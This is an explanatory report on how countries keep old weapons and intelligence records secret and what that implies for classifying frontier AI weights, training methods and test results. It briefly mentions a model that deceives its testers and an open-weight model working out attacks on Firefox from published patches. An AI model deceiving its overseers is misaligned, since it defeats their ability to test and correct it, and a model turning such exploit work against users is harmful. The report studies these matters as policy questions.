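British departments used to send the records they had chosen for preservation to the National Archives after 30 years. In 2009 a review chaired by Paul Dacre, then editor of the *Daily Mail*, recommended cutting the period to 15 years, and in 2010 Parliament set it at 20 years. To catch up, departments had to transfer two years' worth of files every year for ten years from 2013.

To keep a file closed for longer, a department needs approval from the culture secretary, who takes advice from an independent council. Anyone can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If the department refuses, the requester can appeal to the independent Information Commissioner and then to an independent tribunal. The Act does not cover the intelligence agencies. No British law closes weapons records permanently, but ministers can keep renewing their approval, which has much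 the same effect for a bomb design.

Late in 2018, historians discovered that files on Britain's early nuclear programme, some of them open for decades, had disappeared from the reading room of the National Archives. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which cleans up old nuclear sites, and the Ministry of Defence wanted to check them for sensitive information. The archives later returned some of the files, but others were still unavailable years later. Like the American searches of the late 1990s, the review could not retrieve notes and photographs that readers had already taken. The shorter closure period did not prevent the withdrawal, because it governs when a department must hand over a file, not whether the file stays open.

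### France

French law treats access to old records as a right. Under a law of July 2008, records containing defence secrets open after 50 years, down from 60. The same law permanently closed any record that could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Historians can ask to see other closed records early, but not these. The word "locate" is so broad that it could cover a century-old list of gas shell depots.

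In France, a reader who is refused access goes first to an independent commission, which gives an opinion, and then to the administrative courts. Historians went to court after archives began strictly enforcing a government instruction on secrecy in 2020. It required officials to declassify every stamped document individually before releasing it, even if its 50-year closure period had ended. Researchers lost access to papers on the Second World War and the Algerian war, including some they had already cited in books.

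Archivists and historians sued, and on 2 July 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled for them. The court held that Parliament had given readers a right to the documents after 50 years, and that the government could not add a further condition by instruction.

Four weeks later a new law confirmed that a document loses its classification when the closure period ends. But it also let officials keep four kinds of record closed beyond 50 years:

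- technical details of sensitive sites, such as military bases and nuclear plants, until they go out of use;
- the design and use of military equipment that the armed forces still have;
- the working methods of the intelligence services;
- the organization and protection of the nuclear deterrent.

The last two stay closed until officials judge that they have lost their operational value. The historians had won their case, but the government got a narrower version of what it wanted.

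France has been more open with the records of its 193 nuclear tests in the Pacific, which ended in 1996. After veterans and Polynesian groups went to court, the defence ministry released some 2,000 pages in 2013. In March 2021, journalists and Princeton researchers used them to argue that the state had underestimated how much fallout had reached the islanders. That July, President Emmanuel Macron promised in Tahiti to open the archives, except for anything that would help a country build a bomb. A commission that included Polynesian representatives then oversaw the release of tens of thousands of documents.

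Thousands of people had reason to demand these files for compensation claims, much as electricity companies had wanted reactor knowledge in the 1950s. Officials could also fairly easily separate medical and fallout records from weapon designs.

### Russia

Russia's 1993 law on state secrets limits secrecy to 30 years, but an interagency commission can extend that period in exceptional cases. Anyone may ask officials to declassify a document and go to court if they refuse. The law also lets officials classify information that belongs to private companies and citizens, with compensation for their losses. A Russian AI company could therefore lose the right to publish its own research even if it had never taken a government contract.

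Russia's first release of records from the Soviet bomb project was a mistake. In 1992 a Russian journal on the history of science printed Soviet spies' reports from the 1940s on the American bomb. Officials halted distribution after physicists warned that parts of the reports might still help someone build a bomb, but some copies had already reached readers.

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an official edition of documents on the Soviet atomic project. Its editors, working with the atomic energy ministry, published thousands of pages in about a dozen books from 1998. Historians can now follow the programme week by week through decrees, budgets and letters from its scientists. But the edition stops in the mid-1950s, and the editors removed technical details. It resembles the official American histories more than an open archive, since the state chose what to print.

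In 2014 Russia's interagency commission extended the secrecy of many security police records dating from 1917 to 1991 for another 30 years. A record from 1917 could therefore stay secret until 2044, 127 years after it was written. The commission used the exception to the 30-year limit on secrecy, so it did not need to change the limit itself.

### Israel

Israel opens most defence records after 50 years, but its intelligence and nuclear bodies can keep theirs closed for 90. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu extended the period for these bodies from 50 years to 70 in 2010, and to 90 in 2019. A paper that the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1960 was due to open in 2010, but the first extension moved that date to 2030 and the second to 2050. A researcher can petition the Supreme Court against a refusal, but judges in security cases depend heavily on what officials tell them.

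From the early 2000s, staff of the defence ministry's security department also visited archives around the country and removed papers that were already open. The newspaper *Haaretz* described the operation in 2019. Some of the papers concerned the nuclear programme and others the expulsion and flight of Palestinians in 1948. Historians had already quoted some of the papers. Yehiel Horev, who had started the operation as head of the department, defended it partly on the grounds that a missing original makes a historian's claim harder to prove. He was probably right, but that argument has little to do with protecting weapons.

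Israel also censors the press before publication, under emergency regulations that Britain introduced in 1945, when it ruled Palestine. Journalists must submit articles on certain security subjects to a military censor. In 1989 the Supreme Court limited the censor to cases where publication would almost certainly cause real harm. Even so, Israeli reporters usually attribute statements about the country's nuclear weapons to "foreign reports", because the government does not acknowledge having any.

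Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986 and served 18 years in prison. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country. It has repeatedly renewed the ban, although his knowledge was decades old and the photographs had appeared around the world.

### China

China has two sets of rules that can keep an old document closed. The first appears in the *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), from NPC Observer, a site on Chinese legislation. Secrecy normally lasts no more than 30 years for the highest level, 20 for the middle one and 10 for the lowest. It ends automatically when the period runs out, unless the body that classified the information, or its superior, extends it beforehand. The law sets no limit on the number of extensions. If officials disagree over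 whether something is secret, the secrecy administration decides.

The second set of rules governs archives. The *Archives Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), as published by China Daily, generally closes records for 25 years, down from 30 under the 1987 law. Archives may withhold records for longer if they involve national security or are "unsuitable for disclosure", so a paper can stop being a state secret and remain closed. The archive and the body that produced or transferred a record review its release together. A reader who thinks an archive has broken the rules can complain to the archives administration, which is part of the same system.

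China's Foreign Ministry opened its archive in 2004. The Japan Times' *China creeps toward a culture of openness* (2004) reported that the first release contained about 3,000 files from 1949 to 1955, roughly 1 percent of the ministry's 330,000. Later releases included more than 41,000 files from 1960 to 1965, which China Daily (2008) said covered the 1962 border war with India and the quarrel with the Soviet Union. Many foreign historians came to use the archive.

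China's Foreign Ministry closed its archive in 2012 without a public explanation. The archive reopened the following year, but the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Ministry Archive* reports that officials had reclassified 90 percent of the documents that had been available. About 8,000 of 80,000 remained, and a historian told the South China Morning Post that those were "basically useless". The archive closed again in 2014 and had reopened by the end of 2016.

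A researcher writing for the Wilson Center visited the archive in July 2017 and found even fewer documents than a colleague had counted in 2013. Nearly all came from two uncontroversial departments, one of which dealt with protocol. Readers needed an official letter of introduction and had to name the countries and years they were studying. When the researcher entered search terms that seemed unrelated to the stated topic, an archivist came over and asked whether it had changed. The researcher did not dare to search for the Cultural Revolution.

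The newest of these papers dated from 1965, so even the longest ordinary secrecy period would have ended by 1995. As far as outsiders could tell, none of them described a weapon that China still relied on. Historians have linked the closure to the change of leadership in 2012, but nobody outside the government knows the reason. Fear of drawing attention also makes the loss harder to study. CLIR's *The Chinese Archive* (2023), a guide to research in Chinese archives, kept the historians it interviewed anonymous because of the political climate.

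In February 2024 China revised its State Secrets Law, effective that May. The revision placed secrecy work expressly under the leadership of the Communist Party and introduced rules on derivative classification. It also required organizations to protect data that become secret only when combined, a concern the American government had also raised in the *Progressive* case. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, gives most weight to a new category, "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some harmful effect if disclosed. The law left the details to later regulations, and WilmerHale expected the vagueness to encourage self-censorship.

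The revision does require organizations to review their secrets every year and officials to base the scope of secrecy on necessity. But the organizations that classify the information also carry out the review.

### How the five systems compare

| Country | Ordinary closure period | Exemption for weapons | Independent appeal | Known reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20 years | Ministers can approve longer retention and renew it | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | Withdrawal of open nuclear files in 2018 |
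| France | 50 years for defence secrets | Permanent closure of records that would help someone make or find weapons of mass destruction | Advisory commission, then the courts | Document-by-document declassification from 2020, which a court ended in 2021 |
| Russia | 30 years | A commission can extend secrecy | Courts, at least formally | Security police records closed for 30 more years in 2014 |
| Israel | 50 years for most defence records | 90 years for nuclear and intelligence bodies | Supreme Court | Removal of open papers from the early 2000s |
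| China | 25 years for archives; up to 30 for state secrets | Extensions with no stated limit | None | Most of the Foreign Ministry archive closed by 2013 |

The United States is therefore not unusual in releasing secrets slowly. It automatically declassifies ordinary secrets sooner than France or Israel, and few countries have a similar appeals panel. The American born-secret rule is more distinctive, although French records on weapon design also have no release date.

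In these five countries, the length of the closure period matters less than who controls the exceptions. Britain and Russia have fairly short official periods, yet officials in both have kept records closed, or closed them again, when they wanted to. An independent court helped French historians more than the 50-year rule alone had, because it forced the government to defend its restrictions in public and to ask Parliament for new ones. All five governments have, or almost certainly have, nuclear weapons, so the comparison cannot show how a country without them would behave.

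None of these governments had to own a company or a laboratory to keep the records closed. These cases support the weak claim that secrecy tends to outlast its reasons. They are weaker evidence for the strong claim, because most of the closed files concern history, and withholding a diplomatic cable from 1962 doesn't stop anyone from doing scientific research today.

### Travel limits for Chinese AI researchers

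China has restricted the people who build AI more openly than it has restricted their research. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May, said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms. Some private AI engineers already had to report their trips, but not necessarily to ask permission. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said officials were choosing people for their importance to the country and not just their rank or employer. The industry ministry did not comment.

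In September the limits began to cover the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips, according to a further Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the family of everyone on the list. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

New border rules had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials can stop citizens from leaving over breaches of technology export or import rules that endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit national security offences abroad can face a ban of six months to three years when they return. China's internet regulator said the rules were not aimed at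 ordinary travellers. The rules followed Beijing's decision in April to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore.

The travel limits look much like those in the State Secrets Law, which requires people in secret posts to get approval before going abroad. After they leave the post, the law restricts their travel and employment for a period, and their duty to keep the secrets continues after that period ends. The law lists science and technology among the possible subjects of state secrets, and its duties also apply to private companies. But the reports do not say that officials have classified the AI researchers' work or given them secret posts. Beijing may be applying similar limits to people outside the secrecy system.

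DeepSeek has published its model weights and detailed papers, so the Chinese state probably does not regard all of the company's research as secret. Travel limits are meant to keep researchers from taking their experience to a foreign employer. But Bloomberg noted that the limits might lead engineers with global ambitions to leave earlier in their careers, before they became important enough to be restricted.

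### AI testing in Britain and France

Britain and France set up their AI testing bodies inside government without a special secrecy law for them. The British institute, founded in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the technology ministry. Companies have given it access to their models by agreement, and it has published some results while withholding details that could help an attacker. Its staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act applies to them. Under the ordinary 20-year rule, a test record from 2026 need not reach the National Archives until 2046, when it will probably interest only historians.

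British law also protects company secrets without classifying them. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose certain trade secrets for a foreign power. An AI company can still publish its own methods, which it could not do if they were state secrets.

France created its institute for AI evaluation and security in 2025. The prime minister's office for defence and national security, one of the two bodies that steer the institute, also drew up the secrecy instruction that the Conseil d'État partly struck down in 2021. France can already control sensitive research without classifying it. Since 2012, laboratories have been able to set up restricted zones, where a newcomer needs a favourable opinion from the ministry before starting work. Researchers inside can normally still publish. A government could use such zones to decide who does AI research while leaving the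 results open, much as China's travel limits control people more than papers.

### Whether a rival's secrecy makes release harder

Officials deciding whether to release a method have to guess whether a rival already has it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that release would be worth $60 million to a country's companies and researchers but would cost the country $300 million if its rival did not yet know the method. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival lacks the method is below 20 percent. That chance is zero if the rival has published the method, but if the rival publishes nothing, officials might put it at 40 percent, which gives an expected cost of $120 million. The rival's officials may be making the same calculation, so both governments could keep a method secret from each other when both already know it.

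Events in fusion research fit this account. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Western officials then knew that the Soviets already had some of the information they were keeping secret, and Britain and the United States soon declassified their own work.

A government can also stop publishing information it used to release because of how its rivals behave. In 2010 Britain announced that it had no more than 225 nuclear warheads. In March 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile, citing a worsening security environment and the value of leaving adversaries uncertain. Russia and China had published no comparable totals.

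The United States made the opposite choice in 2021 and 2024, when it published new warhead totals even though China published none. A rival's secrecy makes release harder to defend, but a government can still go ahead if it thinks openness will reassure its allies or embarrass its opponent. However, a warhead total is much safer to publish than a weapon design, and an AI training method is more like a design.

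Competition can even favour release, as it did with American reactor knowledge in the 1950s. Chinese companies now give away capable models, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* similarly argues that Australia and its partners should not copy China's travel controls, but should keep researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose, with carefully designed security safeguards.

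As long as Chinese AI companies keep publishing, American officials can read their papers, test their models and see which American secrets have lost their value. If Beijing extended its controls from travel to publication, those officials would know much less about what Chinese companies could do. The travel limits have already removed one source of that knowledge, since researchers who cannot attend foreign conferences cannot talk to American colleagues there.

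## How far the nuclear pattern would apply to AI

American advocates of AI secrecy mostly want to keep American research from China. Their proposals range from tighter security at private companies to a single government project.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people). He wrote that the leading AI companies guarded their model weights and training methods no better than an ordinary start-up would, and that China could steal both.

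Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work in secure rooms, under clearances and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Companies would cut off their data centres, including those that run finished models, from outside networks. He thought this would need the government's help, because companies can't threaten to imprison people for leaks and know much less than the NSA about foreign spies. But he believed the research methods could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

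The purpose was to gain time. Aschenbrenner expected that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for making AI safe, including perhaps six extra months of research at the most dangerous stage. If the lead were only one or two months, he expected an arms race with no such margin.

He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a lead of t years in methods is equivalent to having 10^(0.5t) times as much computing power. A two-year lead is equivalent to ten times as much, but a three-month lead to only about 1.3 times as much.

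By December 2026 the gap was close to the lower figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available American one. Chinese companies could have stolen American methods, as Aschenbrenner predicted. They could also have found the methods themselves, read about them, or trained their models on American models' answers.

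Secrecy would also slow the American companies it protected. Aschenbrenner used a 10 percent slowdown as an example and argued that working at 90 percent speed was better than having everything stolen. Over two years, a 10 percent slowdown would mean 2.4 months less progress, which is most of a three-month lead. Secrecy would therefore increase the lead only if it slowed Chinese companies more than American ones.

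His essay on security gives no date or condition for ending the secrecy. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, officials would have a reason to continue it for as long as the two countries compete.

Later proposals are narrower. The 2026 plan by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would divide training methods into compartments. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights. He said most laboratory work would not require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model, so only small groups would need to work in secure rooms. The article also suggests using the months before a model's release to prepare for its effects, for example by letting security firms use the model to find and repair flaws. Under that plan, secrecy about the model's abilities would end when the company released it, although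 the company might never release its best models.

### Proposals for a central project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. It proposes a board of technical experts, which Congress would authorize to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Staff could dispute safety decisions through a representative who kept them anonymous, and both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause.

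Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to plan the project's "end-state" from the beginning. By this she means how they would respond to threats of attack, and how they would use a decisive advantage without violence or depriving other countries of their sovereignty. A project could settle both questions and still have no plan for releasing its research.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats how to end a national project, and how to abandon one that proved too dangerous, as open research problems. Barnett and Scher think such a project would reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists but carry a high risk of "lock-in", in which harmful conditions such as authoritarian rule become permanent. They would prefer an international halt to frontier AI development, and say decades of research might be needed before it could safely resume. Restrictions under a halt could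 therefore last as long as many nuclear secrets have, though for a different reason.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects a permanent division between commercial AI and a classified national security track built on different data. So far, the Pentagon has mostly adapted commercial models. If Grogan is right, officials might be able to leave commercial research open, but outsiders would know little about the models the state used.

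### Uranium and chips

A country with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Partly for that reason, the United States could publish a good deal of physics and reactor engineering without enabling every reader to build a bomb. Frontier AI similarly depends on advanced chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. As long as governments can control the supply of chips, they can release more of the methods with less risk.

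But chips are easier to obtain than plutonium, and a researcher may not need many of them. According to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

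Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing than testing it in a small experiment, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A government that controlled the biggest data centres could therefore slow the training of frontier models, but it would struggle to stop outsiders from discovering new methods.

Control over chips could also let the government decide who does frontier research without classifying any of it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct supplies needed for national defence, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people disagree about whether this is practical. The government would keep such a power even if it declassified every training method.

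### How quickly rivals catch up

Secrets about AI may lose their value sooner than secrets about nuclear weapons. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, whereas rivals have been catching up with the best AI models within months.

Estimates of the delay vary with the test. Raschka's 93 days is for general ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average delay of four months for open-weight models between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the October delay in hacking at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier found a delay of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

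Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. All of these figures leave out unreleased models, so the real American lead is probably longer.

If the government classified AI research, foreign rivals might take longer to catch up. Chinese companies can now study American papers and buy access to American models. If officials stopped both, rivals would have to discover more for themselves. This is a good argument for secrecy, but secrecy would also deprive American companies of customers and outside ideas.

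Independent discovery would limit the benefit of classifying AI research. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography within months of each other, and warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. Two American companies with similar staff and equipment are more likely to make the same discovery than an American and a Chinese company, so a foreign rival would probably take longer to follow.

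A model can lose its competitive value and still be dangerous. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before users had received the update. The model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It did not need to be the world's best model to do this. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from such progress that governments could no longer reserve powerful hacking tools for responsible users. He is probably right over a period of years, but a six-month delay is long enough to patch many computers.

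Officials have a much better case for long secrecy about instructions for a biological weapon than about a faster training method. The instructions could remain dangerous for decades, whereas keeping the method secret would mainly preserve a lead over rivals.

### Customers and copies

Unlike buyers of reactors, most AI customers need only a model's answers. There would therefore be strong commercial pressure against a ban on selling access to models, but weaker pressure against a rule that kept training methods secret.

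Selling access to an AI model makes its weights harder to protect, whereas a uranium customer learns very little about centrifuges from the fuel. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. A competitor with access can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this to build its R1 model.

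A release of weights is also permanent, because officials can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government that publishes a reactor design can still refuse to supply the fuel, but anyone with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. Cautious officials would therefore have reason to delay releasing weights even after they were willing to release the methods.

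### When a secret is worthless but still secret

If officials classified a training method for ten years in January 2027 and a Chinese company published the same method 93 days later, secrecy would have protected the American lead for 2.5 percent of that period. If the company published after seven months, the share would be about 6 percent.

The American researchers who invented the method would still have to keep it secret until 2037, unless officials declassified it earlier. They could not teach it to uncleared colleagues or move their own code to an ordinary computer.

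Under the ordinary classification system, an American competitor with no government contract could read the Chinese paper and use the method freely, which would put the company that invented it at a disadvantage in its own country. Under a born-secret law, the competitor might be breaking the law too, even if its engineers had never seen anything classified.

The method's spread gives the company a strong argument for declassification. Officials might reply that confirming the method would show China which of its ideas the Americans considered important. That concern could reasonably justify a few more months of classification, but hardly the rest of a decade.

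### A company classified in 2027 and sold in 2032

In a hypothetical case, Congress passes a born-secret law in 2027 for the weights and training methods of the most capable models, and the law survives constitutional challenges. The government takes a 10 percent stake in a leading AI company and gives it classified contracts. The company owns its data centres and continues to sell access to models that officials have approved. In 2032 the government sells its shares on the stock market, with no special conditions, and leaves the law and the contracts in place.

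The table shows who would hold each decision in 2033.

| | Who may see | Who may do the work | Who may publish | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Government | Company, within government limits | Government | Company, with government approval |
| Training methods | Government | Government, through permits | Government | Company, with government approval |
| Test results | Government | Government, with help from the company | Government | Nobody, because the government owns them |
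| Staff | Government, through clearances | Company chooses among cleared people | Government, for anything secret | Any employer may hire them, but they must keep the secrets |
| Sites | Government, for secure areas | Company, in rooms the government has approved | Government, for security plans | Company, after it has removed secret material |

The sale of the shares changed none of these entries. It ended the government's dividends and its votes at shareholder meetings. Even if every new shareholder voted to publish the weights, the directors could not lawfully do so.

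The state's power over the 2027 weights would matter little by 2033. Even with a delay of ten months, the longest estimate above, an open-weight model would match a model from December 2027 by October 2028. But the state would have lasting control of frontier research, because the law would also cover new work, including whatever the company trained in 2033.

Test results would be easier to release. Because the government produced them, the ordinary classification order would apply, and a result from 2027 would normally have a release date, perhaps in 2037, unless it contained nuclear information.

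The buildings would be the easiest part to return to ordinary business. The company could wipe the machines and rent them to a bank.

The outcome would differ if Congress had passed no law and the secrecy depended on the contracts. In 2033 the new owners could give up the classified work, return the secret material and start again with commercial research. They would then decide who did the new work and who published it, but the old material would stay secret.

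Starting again would be hard if the company had to go back to its own methods from 2027. If the computing needed kept halving every eight months, the rate cited earlier, those methods would need about 500 times (2⁹) as much computing as the best ones of 2033. But the company could start from a good open-weight model that was only months behind. It could therefore leave classified work by building on open research, which a maker of nuclear weapons has never been able to do. Officials would still have to accept that its engineers were not reusing classified ideas, and the safest approach would be to agree in the original contract on how to test for that.

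### Twenty-five years of models

A record classified in 2027 under the standard twenty-five-year limit would open at the end of 2052. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on about 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on about 1 September, 84 days later. At that rate, a company would release about 109 models before the record opened.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index by late October 2026. Counting those fourteen months as one generation gives about 21 generations in twenty-five years, though that number exaggerates the change because the steps were small.

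The closure period suits warheads better than training methods. The W76 has been in service since the late 1970s, so a design secret from its early years could still help an enemy. A two-year period for training methods would be longer than every estimate of the delay given above. Officials could keep a longer period for the few facts that would still help someone cause mass deaths.

### Terms that could keep reversal possible

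Expiry dates have worked best when officials could not extend them alone. The ban on large shareholdings in USEC ended on schedule after three years. Invention secrecy orders are limited to a year, but more than 6,000 have accumulated because agencies can renew them. An AI secrecy law could expire after five years unless Congress voted to keep it. Congress might renew it routinely, but the law's supporters would at least have to defend it in public.

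A classification guide could cover a particular way of making a model attack power stations without covering training methods as a whole. Similarly, under the nuclear rules of 1967 and 1972, new enrichment research stayed open until it showed practical promise. But inspectors found defects in most of the guides they examined, and guides for AI would also need frequent revision. The Energy Department must review its guides only once every five years, and in that time a company releasing a model every 84 days would release about 21.

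An independent board could oversee the release of classified AI research. The Kennedy assassination records board was the most successful American mechanism for releasing secret records, although few subjects attract as much public interest. The permanent panel that hears declassification appeals has been far slower. An AI board would need technical staff and short deadlines, with release as the default if an agency missed one. Congress could give these duties to the kind of board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, but a separate board would be safer because members who had approved a project might be reluctant to publish evidence against it.

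The law could give researchers a right to publish evidence that a model deceives its testers or that a common safety method fails, once they had removed details that would help an attacker. Hastings-Woodhouse's channels for dissent would inform the project's leaders but not scientists elsewhere.

There is little evidence about how well such a right would work. The 2009 order already forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but that did not help the former officials who complained in court about the review of their writing. Voluntary arrangements, such as the list of warning signs that the National Nuclear Security Administration shared with Anthropic, have done better, but an agency can end them at any time. Scher lists review before publication among the ways to enforce research limits, and a safety researcher would probably have to accept some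 review. The intelligence agencies' target of thirty working days would be a reasonable limit if she could publish when the reviewers missed it.
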